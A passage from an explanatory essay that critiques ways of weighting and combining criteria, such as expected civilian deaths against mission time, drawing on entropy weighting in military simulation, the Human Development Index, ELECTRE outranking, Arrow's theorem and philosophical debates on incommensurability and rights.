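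Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, apply it to military ethics, with partial funding from the US Department of Defense. A simulation may run through too many situations for a commander to judge the ethical trade-off in each. Akay and colleagues want humans to design the ethical measures beforehand, software to weight them during the simulation, and humans to choose between a few final options afterwards.

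Their main method has four steps:

1. Simulate each option in many situations and record its result on each criterion.
2. Calculate the variance, which measures how much the results differ from one situation to another, for every pair of option and criterion.
3. For each criterion r, divide each option's variance by the total for all options. Call this share p.
4. Calculate the entropy E(r) = −Σ p log₂ p, and divide it by the sum of the entropies of all criteria to get the weight.

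In the example, the score ranks two types of scenario by how favourable they are for using an autonomous weapon. The criteria are force protection, which stands for military advantage, and proportionality, which stands for ethical considerations. Akay and colleagues drew 1,200 samples from a distribution instead of running a real simulation.

| | Force protection: mean (variance) | Proportionality: mean (variance) |
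|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

For force protection, the shares of variance are 0.74 and 0.26, and the entropy is 0.83. For proportionality, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, and the entropy is 0.72. Dividing each entropy by the sum of the two gives weights of 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality. Akay and colleagues tried two other formulas as well.

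| Formula | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference between entropies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 2 ranks first under the second formula, and Scenario 1 ranks first under the other two. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgment is important to the result. But none of the three formulas measures how much proportionality matters.

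The entropy formula gives more weight to a criterion whose variance is similar for all options, because entropy is highest when the variances are equal. It was meant to give such a criterion less weight. The usual correction, using one minus the entropy, changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.62, and Scenario 2 wins.

The second formula does use an expert's estimates of the shares of variance, which were 0.7 and 0.3 for force protection and 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality. It gives a criterion more weight the further the data are from the estimate. Proportionality has a weight of 0.93 because the expert's estimate for it was less accurate. If the expert had correctly estimated its shares at 0.2 and 0.8, its weight would have been zero. With only two criteria, the third formula produces weights of 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the data.

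Akay and colleagues acknowledge that their weights differ from subjective importance, but they reply that the commander has already approved the measures, including ranges that reflect how much each ethical dimension matters. But if the measures already contain the commander's values, software should add the measures up as they are. Reweighting them by their variance changes the exchange rates that the commander approved.

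### When the options set the price of a death

The deeper problem is the idea that a criterion deserves little weight if it varies little. Akay and colleagues argue that if casualties stay high in all scenarios, they "contribute less to the decision and should be given less weight". They are right that such casualties contribute less, but this doesn't justify a lower weight. If every plan kills the same number of people, deaths can't affect the ranking at any weight. Cutting the weight matters only when the plans differ in deaths, and then it shrinks a real difference.

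The more common version of entropy weighting, which looks at how much the results differ between options, makes this easy to see. It divides each plan's result by the total for all plans, calculates the entropy of these shares on a scale from 0 to 1, and makes the weight proportional to one minus the entropy. Take three plans that last 20, 40 and 60 minutes:

| Expected deaths in the three plans | Weight of deaths | One death offsets |
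|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 and 8 | 0.05 | 17 seconds |
| 9, 5 and 1 | 0.74 | 17 minutes |

The rates use the original ranges of 0 to 10 deaths and 0 to 60 minutes. A death is worth sixty times as much in the second set of plans as in the first, only because the plans in the second set differ more. The commander who counts one death as equal to 24 minutes of delay would choose the slowest plan in the first set, because it saves two more people and takes 40 minutes longer. The entropy weights give the best score to the fastest plan, under which those two people die.

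The adjustment that any weight needs when the range changes doesn't explain this difference, because a correct adjustment keeps the exchange rate constant. Even if the software rescales each set of plans to its own worst and best results, one death goes from being equivalent to just under a minute to being equivalent to 14 minutes.

Variance is useful for a different purpose, deciding where to test. This is partly what Akay and colleagues intend, since they want to steer a simulation towards risky situations, and a criterion that varies widely is a good place to look for them. However, they also propose that an autonomous weapon could derive its own weights from variance and then decide whether to fire.

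### Whose judgment, and what if people disagree?

Swing weighting records the judgment of whoever answers the questions, and the method doesn't specify whether that should be a commander, an ethicist or the residents of the town. Equal weights reflect the designer's decisions about which criteria to list and how to group them. Entropy weights depend on the designer's choice of formula and on the options being compared. Experts who tune a battle score by hand and reviewers who grade AI companies at their discretion apply their own judgment, often without stating a trade-off rate.

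Analysts can also infer weights from past decisions. Dawes describes studies that fitted a weighted sum to an expert's judgments and found that the sum usually predicted outcomes better than the expert, probably because it was more consistent. A military system could learn a commander's exchange rate between goals from her record in the same way. But there is no outcome that analysts could use to check whether the fitted rate removed her lapses or repeated them, and she might reject the rate if she saw it.

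Dawes also reports a case from the 1970s, when the Denver police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties and minority groups objected. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman got the policymakers to name the qualities that mattered: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city council and all the other parties accepted the bullet that scored highest.

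The new bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure, so any positive weights would have favoured it. But for eight of the bullets, no other bullet was better on both stopping power and harm, so the choice among those eight depended on the weights. The ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave about two-thirds of the total to avoiding harm and one-third to stopping power. Counting both kinds of harm is defensible because they fall on different people, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone had argued for a two-thirds weight on avoiding harm.

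The other common way to avoid settling a disagreement over weights is to average them. If one officer's rate is six minutes per death and another's is 24, their weights for deaths are 0.5 and 0.8. The average weight of 0.65 corresponds to about 11 minutes, whereas the average of the two rates is 15, and neither officer holds either view. Plan B wins at both averages, and the display doesn't show that the first officer would have chosen Plan A. Scoring the plans once with each officer's weights would show the disagreement, and someone with the authority could then settle it.

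## How the parts are combined

Two officers who agree on the criteria, the ranges and the weights can still choose different plans, because adding the scaled results is only one way to combine them. The rules differ mainly in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. With the original ranges and equal weights, the two mission plans compare as follows:

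| Rule | Plan A (20 min, 4 deaths) | Plan B (45 min, 1 death) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.633 | 0.575 | A |
| Weighted product | 0.632 | 0.474 | A |
| Lowest score counts | 0.6 | 0.25 | A |
| Strict priority to deaths | 4 deaths | 1 death | B |
| Ceiling of 3 deaths, then fastest | over the ceiling | 45 min | B |
| Ceiling of 5 deaths, then fastest | 20 min | 45 min | A |
| Majority of criteria | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | neither |

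### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest

A weighted sum allows full compensation, meaning that a large enough gain on one part can offset a loss on another. With linear scales, one fewer death offsets six extra minutes whether the plan is quick or slow. The simple averages in some AI safety rankings work the same way.

A weighted product raises each scaled result to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

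P = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × …

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean. A very low result on one criterion pulls the whole product down, so the exchange rate depends on the plan. For small changes with equal weights and the original ranges, one death offsets this many minutes:

(60 − minutes) ÷ (10 − deaths)

The rate is 6.7 minutes per life for Plan A and 1.7 for Plan B. For a plan that takes 59 minutes with 4 expected deaths, it is 10 seconds, because the plan is so close to the 60-minute limit that the formula gives each remaining second a very high value relative to a life. Any plan that takes the full 60 minutes scores zero, whether it results in no deaths or nine.

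The product is less sensitive to the ranges than the sum is, but only at the best end. Moving the best end of a range multiplies every plan's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but moving the worst end can reverse it. For example, if deaths range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, Plan B wins, 0.447 to 0.365.

When a plan's overall score is its lowest score on any criterion, a good result on one criterion cannot compensate for a bad result on another, but the rule protects only the criterion with the lowest scaled result. Plan B's lowest score is for speed, so its expected deaths could rise from 1 to 7 without changing its overall score.

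The economist Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, uses one formula that covers all three rules. With general weights, it is

S = (Σ wᵢ vᵢ^(1 − 1/σ))^(1 ÷ (1 − 1/σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one criterion can replace another. The formula approaches the weighted sum as σ grows without limit, the weighted product as σ approaches 1, and the lowest score as σ approaches 0. A builder who is unsure which rule to use can therefore try values of σ in between and see where the ranking changes.

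### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched from adding the parts of its Human Development Index to multiplying them. The index, published since 1990, combines a country's life expectancy, education and income with equal weights. It was meant as an alternative to judging development by income alone.

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explain the change on behalf of the office that produces the index. The old arithmetic mean let a high result in one dimension make up for a low result in another at a constant rate, no matter how low that result was. They thought this was wrong because people need a basic level of each dimension to benefit from the others. For example, access to education is of little use to someone who is starving. They chose the geometric mean as a compromise between full compensation and none.

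Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy under the new formula. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, gives these figures:

| | Income that offsets one year of life expectancy | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 a year | under 0.3% |
| Liberia | $5.51 a year | 1.7% |
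| Richest countries | about $9,000 a year | about 10% |

Zimbabwe's index would rise if the country adopted a policy that raised average income by 52 cents a year and shortened life expectancy by a year. Average income in the richest country was 460 times that in the poorest, but the implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times as high.

The formula explains why. The index uses the logarithm of income, and in 2010 its ranges were $163 to $108,211 for income and 20 to 83.2 years for life expectancy. If Y is average income and L is life expectancy, the geometric mean implies that one year of life is worth

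Y × ln(Y ÷ 163) ÷ (L − 20)

dollars. Zimbabwe's income was barely above $163, so the logarithm was close to zero. With the same ranges, the arithmetic mean would have valued a year of life at about 10 per cent of average income in every country. The switch therefore cut the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe more than thirtyfold, although its purpose was to stop income from making up so easily for poor health. Ravallion found that it lowered the value in all but eight of 169 countries.

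The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi used Ravallion's work to argue that the new index made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez, the index office's head of research, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and not welfare, so nobody should read its trade-offs as the value of a life. He said the large differences between countries reflect only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. He also noted that the new formula put Africa's average at 62.3 per cent of the world's, compared with 64.1 per cent under the old one.

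Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that the office had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could not reasonably call the new ones irrelevant. This seems right, since a government that wants to improve its score can exploit the trade-offs whatever the index is supposed to measure. Rodríguez's explanation also covers only part of the pattern, because Ravallion found that the weight on life expectancy itself had fallen substantially in poor countries.

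Fleurbaey offers a better defence. People would rather live an extra year with Italy's income and education than with Zimbabwe's, so that year can reasonably add more to Italy's index. Saving lives in Zimbabwe can still be more urgent if the world gives priority to worse-off countries, but the UNDP publishes only the country scores, not this second step. This is a good answer to the complaint about comparing countries, but the 52-cent policy is a trade within Zimbabwe. It counts as progress only because the index treats an income of $163 as so disastrous that nothing else matters. Fleurbaey accepts that such a zero point needs either a very strong justification or a check that the conclusions don't depend on it.

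Ravallion proposed replacing the Human Development Index's geometric mean with the Chakravarty index, a different generalisation of the old formula. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, indices of this kind have more sensible trade-offs, but the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly.

The UNDP kept the geometric mean. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the ranges at $100 to $75,000 for income and 20 to 85 years for life expectancy, and use the example of Benin, with an average income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years. With the new minimum of $100, the formula above values a year of life there at about $340, or 9 per cent of income. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the index, so in the nine countries above that level, including Norway and Qatar, no rise in income can offset any loss of life expectancy.

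### Strict priority and ceilings

A commander who objects to all these exchange rates could give civilian deaths strict priority. She would choose the plan with the fewest expected deaths and compare times only to break a tie. Plan B would win, even if it took ten hours. But software that estimates deaths to two decimal places will rarely produce a tie, so time would almost never count. For example, a ten-hour plan with 1.00 expected deaths would beat a ten-minute plan with 1.01.

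A less drastic method is a ceiling, a limit on one criterion that no gain on another can offset. This differs from the casualty cut-offs of some armed forces, which send a strike to a higher commander for approval. With a ceiling of three deaths, only Plan B passes. If the ceiling is five and the fastest plan wins, the software chooses Plan A, and the number of deaths within the ceiling doesn't affect the choice. A plan with five deaths that took 19 minutes would beat Plan A because it is a minute faster, even though one more person would die.

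Setting the ceiling also involves a trade-off. Raising it from three to four would allow Plan A, which is 25 minutes faster than Plan B but has three more expected deaths. A commander who leaves the ceiling at three gives up 8⅓ minutes for each expected death avoided.

The rate is easier to see if planners can adjust a plan gradually. Suppose the fastest plan with D expected deaths takes

T(D) = 70 − 25√D

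minutes, which gives 45 minutes for one death and 20 for four, as in Plans B and A. To find the fastest plan under a ceiling of c deaths, a mathematician would minimise T(D) + λ(D − c). The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty in minutes per death that makes the best plan land exactly on the ceiling. At that point, the penalty must equal the time that a small increase in deaths would save, so λ = 12.5 ÷ √c. Economists call λ the shadow price of the ceiling.

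| Ceiling | Fastest plan | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 45 min | 12.5 min per death |
| 2 deaths | 34.6 min | 8.8 min per death |
| 3 deaths | 26.7 min | 7.2 min per death |
| 4 deaths | 20 min | 6.25 min per death |

A planner who had no ceiling but counted each death as 7.2 minutes would choose the same plan as one with a ceiling of three.

The two planners would disagree on other missions. If avoiding a death took twice as much time, the ceiling of three would have a shadow price of 14.4 minutes. If the fastest plan had only two expected deaths, the shadow price would be zero. A fixed ceiling limits the deaths in each mission but lets the exchange rate between time and deaths vary, while a fixed weight keeps the rate constant and sets no limit on deaths.

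The commander could reply that she never compared lives with minutes, and that 7.2 minutes is the time her rule adds, not what she thinks a life is worth. That may well be true of her reasons, but the rule still adds that much time. Unless someone calculates the shadow price, she won't know whether her ceiling adds seconds or hours.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

A ceiling can also select plans that no weighted sum with straight-line scales would choose. Suppose a Plan D takes 40 minutes, with 2 expected deaths. It is efficient, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. Plan D is 5 minutes faster than Plan B but has one more expected death, so it scores better than Plan B only if avoiding a death is worth less than 5 minutes. It is 20 minutes slower than Plan A but has two fewer expected deaths, so it scores better than Plan A only if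 avoiding a death is worth more than 10 minutes. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so Plan D does not rank first under any weights.

The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* explains this with a graph that shows each plan as a point, with deaths on one axis and minutes on the other. Choosing by a weighted sum means moving a straight line towards zero deaths and zero minutes until it touches the last plan. The weights set the slope of the line. Plan D lies on the side of the line between A and B that is away from zero, so the moving line always reaches A or B last. In mathematical terms, the set of options is not convex there.

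A commander could reasonably choose Plan D if she would accept a second death to save five minutes but thought deaths beyond two were far worse. A rule that picks the fastest plan with at most two deaths selects Plan D, and so would a weighted sum whose scale for deaths steepened sharply enough. However, software that searches for good compromises by trying every set of weights on straight-line scales will never show her Plan D.

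### Outranking and vetoes

Outranking methods compare options in pairs and don't give them scores. Bernard Roy and other researchers developed them in France in the late 1960s, after difficulties with using scores in practice. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, describes the oldest, ELECTRE I. Option x outranks option y if it passes two tests:

1. The criteria on which x is at least as good as y have enough of the total weight, for example 60 per cent.
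2. On no criterion is y better than x by more than a set amount, the veto threshold.

Each criterion's weight goes in full to the plan that does better on it, regardless of the margin. Plan B is 25 minutes slower than Plan A, but it would lose the same weight if it were one minute slower. The weights therefore don't set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another.

With equal weights and a required majority of 60 per cent, neither mission plan outranks the other. If deaths have 60 per cent of the weight, Plan B outranks Plan A, and would do so even if Plan B took three hours. A veto threshold of 20 minutes prevents that, but it also stops Plan B from outranking Plan A at its actual duration, so the commander again has no recommendation. In *ELECTRE Methods*, Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) think these methods work better with more than five criteria.

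They use an example with four equally weighted criteria to show the benefit of a veto:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

Option 1 has the higher sum because its three small advantages make up for a large disadvantage. With a veto threshold of 3 points, Option 1 cannot outrank Option 2, which is 3.1 points better on the fourth criterion. Figueira and colleagues also object that the weighted sum is sensitive to small changes, since raising Option 2's third result from 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order. But a veto can be just as sensitive. In ELECTRE I, raising Option 1's fourth result from 5.4 to 5.6 would remove the veto. Some later versions of ELECTRE reduce this problem by increasing a criterion's opposition gradually as the disadvantage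 grows.

Adding another option can also reverse the order of two existing ones in most ELECTRE methods. Figueira and colleagues reply that such a reversal is useful because it shows the comparison was not robust. Their reply is reasonable if an analyst is there to investigate, but an officer who sees only the final list won't know about the reversal.

### Merging several rankings

Outranking can also go round in circles. Suppose three criteria rank three new plans, P, Q and R:

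| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | P | Q | R |
| Time | Q | R | P |
| Danger to troops | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on two of the three criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for merging several people's rankings into one, and they apply equally to the rankings given by several criteria:

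- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties but without cycles.
- If every criterion ranks one option above another, the merged ranking does too.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- The order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

With three or more options, each rule for combining criteria has to give up at least one of Arrow's five conditions, which he called value judgments, or use more information than rankings. Strict priority makes one criterion a dictator. ELECTRE I doesn't always produce a ranking. The Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking, so adding a third option can change the order of the other two. Planners can also give up the first condition if they know that some combinations of rankings will not occur.

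The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum, because the sum uses how much plans differ on each measure as well as how they rank. If the range of each measure is fixed, the order of two plans depends only on their own results, and there are no cycles. However, someone has to decide how large a gain on one measure makes up for a given loss on another.

This solution is harder to apply when the rankings come from different people. A commander can say how many minutes a death is worth to her, but two officers who disagree about the plans have no agreed unit for measuring which of them cares more. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of preference to another's. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to study what becomes possible if comparisons between people do make sense.

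## Whether lives and speed belong on one scale

A weighted sum of deaths and minutes implies that some number of minutes offsets one death. Many decision analysts think that anyone who chooses between plans like A and B acts on such a number, whether or not they write it down. Some philosophers reply that no such number exists. Others object that even if it did, nobody should use it to decide who dies.

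### The case for stating the rate

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) argues that good decisions need exchange rates, or "value trade-offs", that express the decision-maker's own values. *The Making of Cruel Choices* (Russell, 1990) explains why an official can't avoid them. Russell, an economist who had worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, uses the example of sewage sludge. Dumping it on land mostly puts people at risk, while dumping it at sea mostly harms marine life. The sludge has to go somewhere, so whoever picks the place trades one harm for another, even without calculating an exchange rate.

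For the two mission plans, the argument goes like this:

1. The commander has to choose, and choosing one plan means rejecting the other.
2. If she chooses Plan A, she accepts three more expected deaths to save 25 minutes, as if a death were worth at most 8⅓ minutes. If she chooses Plan B, she acts as if it were worth at least that much.
3. If her choices on different missions imply conflicting rates, she could have done better on both criteria.
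4. She should therefore choose as if she had a single rate, and she can check that rate only if she states it.

The third step is the most persuasive. Suppose she accepts a 30-minute delay on one mission to avoid one expected death, but refuses a 10-minute delay on another that would also avoid one. Reversing both decisions would save 20 minutes with the same number of expected deaths. Such inconsistencies are common in government. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found large differences in the cost per life saved. It also found that, within a broad range, the monetary value placed on a life usually did not change which policy looked best.

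However, the argument proves less than it seems to. A choice shows only a limit on the rate, and perhaps not even that, since the commander may have chosen Plan B because of an order or a promise. The third step also assumes that a minute matters equally on both missions, which is false if the troops are under fire on only one of them. And the need for consistency doesn't show that there was a correct rate, just as a country's need for everyone to drive on the same side of the road doesn't make either side the correct one.

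The mathematics doesn't settle the question either. As *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* notes, theorists have proved from axioms about a rational person's preferences that value trade-offs exist. But the usual axioms include completeness, which means that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Philosophers who believe in incommensurable goods reject that axiom, so a theorem that assumes it can't refute them.

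### The small-improvement argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, yet it doesn't seem to. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Here is a version for the mission:

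1. The commander judges that Plan A is neither better nor worse than Plan B.
2. Plan A+, which takes 19 minutes with 4 expected deaths, is better than Plan A, which takes 20.
3. She doesn't think that Plan A+ is better than Plan B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. So A is neither better than B, worse than B, nor equally good.

The conclusion follows if her judgments are correct. One objection is that they aren't, because one plan is better and she doesn't know which. She might find out by learning more about the roads or the blast. But she could know every such fact and still hesitate, and then the only thing she could be ignorant of is how much a minute matters.

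A different objection is that "better" is vague. Someone with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting the hairs wouldn't settle the question. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the commander's hesitation could also come from vagueness, so the hesitation doesn't show that the plans can't be compared. The philosopher John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, his argument rests on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples.

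Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue against the conclusion from the logic of comparative words. They argue that if two things can be assessed for goodness in the same sense, one must be at least as good as the other, because many inferences that seem obviously valid depend on this principle. If they are right, A and B do have a ranking, but the principle doesn't establish which plan is better or how many minutes a death is worth.

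For someone building software, these views differ less than they seem to. Suppose the commander finds every rate from 6 to 12 minutes per death reasonable, and further thought doesn't narrow it down. The two plans are as before, except that Plan A's duration varies:

| Duration of Plan A | Winner at 6 min per death | Winner at 12 min per death |
|---|---|---|
| 28 min | B | B |
| 20 min | A | B |
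| 19 min | A | B |
| 8 min | A | A |

Consistent with the small-improvement argument, saving one minute doesn't settle the comparison, but saving 12 does. Whether the philosopher calls the middle rows incommensurable or vague, a score with one fixed rate will show a winner there that the commander's values don't support. The software could show her both columns instead of a single score.

### Acting without a ranking

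She still has to pick a plan. Under a proposal that the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization, she may choose any plan as long as no available plan is better. This allows either plan in the middle rows. But a series of permitted choices can leave her with a worse plan than she started with. She could start with Plan A+, switch to Plan B because it isn't worse, and then switch to Plan A because it isn't worse than Plan B. She would end up with a plan that is a minute slower than Plan A+ and no safer.

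Broome answers that choosing one option over another also means choosing it over anything worse than the rejected option. When the commander gives up A+ for B, she also rejects A. She can change her mind, but she can't endorse both decisions at once. Software that revises its plan every few minutes would therefore have to record the options it has rejected. Otherwise, treating unranked plans as interchangeable could gradually make the mission worse.

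### Comparing without a common unit

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two values are incommensurable if they have no common unit, so that nobody can say one is worth 20 units more than the other. They may still be comparable, because people can rank things without measuring the gaps between them.

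Chang also thinks that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main argument for this, which compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than some bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from him to Michelangelo. If such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. In the same way, a version of Plan A with 40 expected deaths is clearly worse than Plan B, and an analyst could remove the deaths one at a time until four remained.

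Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument for parity relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must still be a heap. The objection is serious, but parity could exist even if the argument fails.

A weighted sum needs a common unit, and Chang doubts that there is one. Decision analysts could answer with a suggestion that Chang finds in Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value but thought an agreed currency might be good enough for practical purposes. On this view, a rate of eight minutes per death is a rule that a commander adopts for a certain type of mission, not a measurement, and she can defend it only by defending the choices it leads to.

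Those choices depend on what the minutes are for. Chang argues that no value, even human life, outranks another in every situation. An emergency-room doctor who works 16 hours a day could save more people by working 20. If she spends some of those four hours on good meals instead, she hasn't misjudged the value of life, because a good life has to balance several things. This is a good argument against giving lives strict priority. It doesn't justify a commander's choice to save time for no particular reason, because that choice would cause deaths, while the doctor's only limits how many she prevents.

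### When stating a price does damage

Raz has another argument for incommensurability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks people can have such a relationship only if they refuse to compare companionship with money. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes a person who can save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She argues that the person should ask what they owe to each, and that ranking the overall value of mothers and friends would serve no purpose. Anderson concludes that where a comparison has no practical use, there is no truth about which good is more valuable.

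Chang replies that if friendship and money were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, yet people would gladly give money for a friend if friendship were for sale. That suggests that the two can be compared and that friendship matters much more. Anderson's argument also applies poorly to the mission plans, because the commander has a practical reason to compare them.

But Raz may be right that stating a price can change the people who state it. Russell tells of a man who thought the British Navy "lost its soul" in the Second World War by ordering convoys not to stop for survivors of submarine attacks. The order was rational, since a ship that stopped could also be sunk. Russell accepts that "decisions that are smart may not be wise", though he doubts the man's larger claim that this lost Britain its empire.

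Maclean (1990) argues in *Comparing Values In Environmental Policies* that human life has a value that favours saving as many people as possible, but that it is also sacred. People express this sacredness through rituals, such as rescuing a trapped person as if the cost didn't matter. Maclean concludes that a society may have to tolerate modest inefficiency to protect this attitude. But the inefficiency harms someone, possibly a person who would have lived if the rescuers had gone elsewhere.

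### The objection from rights

The objection from rights applies even if lives and minutes can share a scale. A weighted sum lets enough saved minutes outweigh a civilian's claim not to be killed, even though the person who dies gets none of those minutes. Chang traces this objection to Immanuel Kant, who distinguished things that have a price from persons, who have dignity, and to John Rawls, who argued that a benefit to one person can't compensate another for a hardship.

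In AI ethics, *Decisional value scores* (Waters, Mapp and Honenberger, 2024) proposes similar scores, which rate systems by whether their decisions meet ethical standards, including respect for rights. One version subtracts total ethical costs from total benefits. If a rights violation counts as one of those costs, enough good decisions can cancel it out.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that delay can kill people too. Suppose five hostages are likely to die if the troops take 25 minutes longer. Plan B then has six expected deaths, against four for Plan A, and the hostages' lives matter as much as the bystanders'. An absolute right not to be killed also can't explain why Plan B is better than Plan A, because both plans would violate it. This reply is strong when a delay would cause deaths, but the planners should then score the hostages as expected deaths, not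 as minutes. If saving 25 minutes is only convenient, the reply gives no reason to let it outweigh a death.

Many defenders of rights would also reject adding the deaths to get six, because they think killing a bystander is worse than failing to save a hostage. Consequentialists see no deep difference between the two. No choice of weights is neutral, since even counting both kinds of death equally adopts the consequentialist view.

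An intermediate view holds that rights override other considerations up to a threshold. In Chang's example of a moderate theory, a person may break a duty if doing so would prevent a nuclear holocaust. Another compromise uses rights to set a ceiling on harm and allows trade-offs below it. But a ceiling doesn't protect the people who die when harm stays below it, as a right should, and their claims are no weaker because others are safe.

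Planners could discard every plan that deliberately attacks civilians before the software scores anything, and then weigh only the unintended harm of the remaining plans, as the law of war broadly does. This protects civilians from becoming targets, but someone must still decide how much unintended harm is acceptable.

How that harm is spread may matter too. Four expected deaths could mean four people in a house who will almost certainly die, or 400 people who each face a one per cent risk. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* shows how economists turn small risks into a price. If someone would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value of their life is $1 million. Few such people would accept $1 million in exchange for certain death. The 400 might therefore tolerate a rate that the four would never accept, but the two cases count equally in the score.

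### Value judgments in a technical document

A weight is a value judgment even if a technical appendix lists it beside physical quantities such as blast radius. *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015) distinguishes the ethical judgments analysts make when they set the terms of an analysis from the scientific judgments they make when they conduct it. But values also enter into the scientific judgments.

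The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

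Suppose an analyst has to report whether a building is empty. A check would take m minutes and would save n people if they were inside. If p is the probability that they are inside and a death counts as r minutes, the check is worthwhile when

p × n × r > m

At a rate of six minutes per death, a ten-minute check for five people is justified only if the chance that they are inside is above 33 per cent. At 24 minutes per death, the threshold is 8 per cent. An analyst who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people are inside, but writes "empty", has in effect applied the lower rate, although everyone who reads the report will see the word as a statement of fact.

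Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do, so the analyst should write "20 per cent". This is good advice, although Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports 20 per cent must still accept that this is the probability. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), adds that such decisions occur throughout research. Pathologists who studied whether dioxin causes cancer had to classify ambiguous slides of rat livers, and their classifications affected how dangerous dioxin looked. Someone who labels blurred drone images as "civilian" or "unclear" has the same problem. Douglas argues that scientists may use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence.

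In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Anna Alexandrova discusses what she calls mixed claims, which are empirical claims with at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgment. "The new software recommends safer plans" is a mixed claim if "safer" means a higher composite score. Data can show that the score went up, but whether the plans are safer depends partly on the weights. Alexandrova accepts mixed claims in science, but she wants scientists to state the value judgments and discuss them with the people concerned. Waters and colleagues admit that people may never agree on the ethical concepts that their scores measure.

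The usual defence of a value-free role for analysts is that they can give conditional results. Given the estimates, "Plan B ranks first if a death counts as more than 8⅓ minutes" is true whatever the reader's values. Russell favours a similar division of labour, in which analysts trace the consequences and a politically accountable decision-maker supplies the values. Analysts must still choose which consequences to trace, so their work isn't entirely free of values, but a conditional result easily lets them leave the exchange rate between deaths and minutes to someone with the authority to choose it.

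### People's refusal to make the trade

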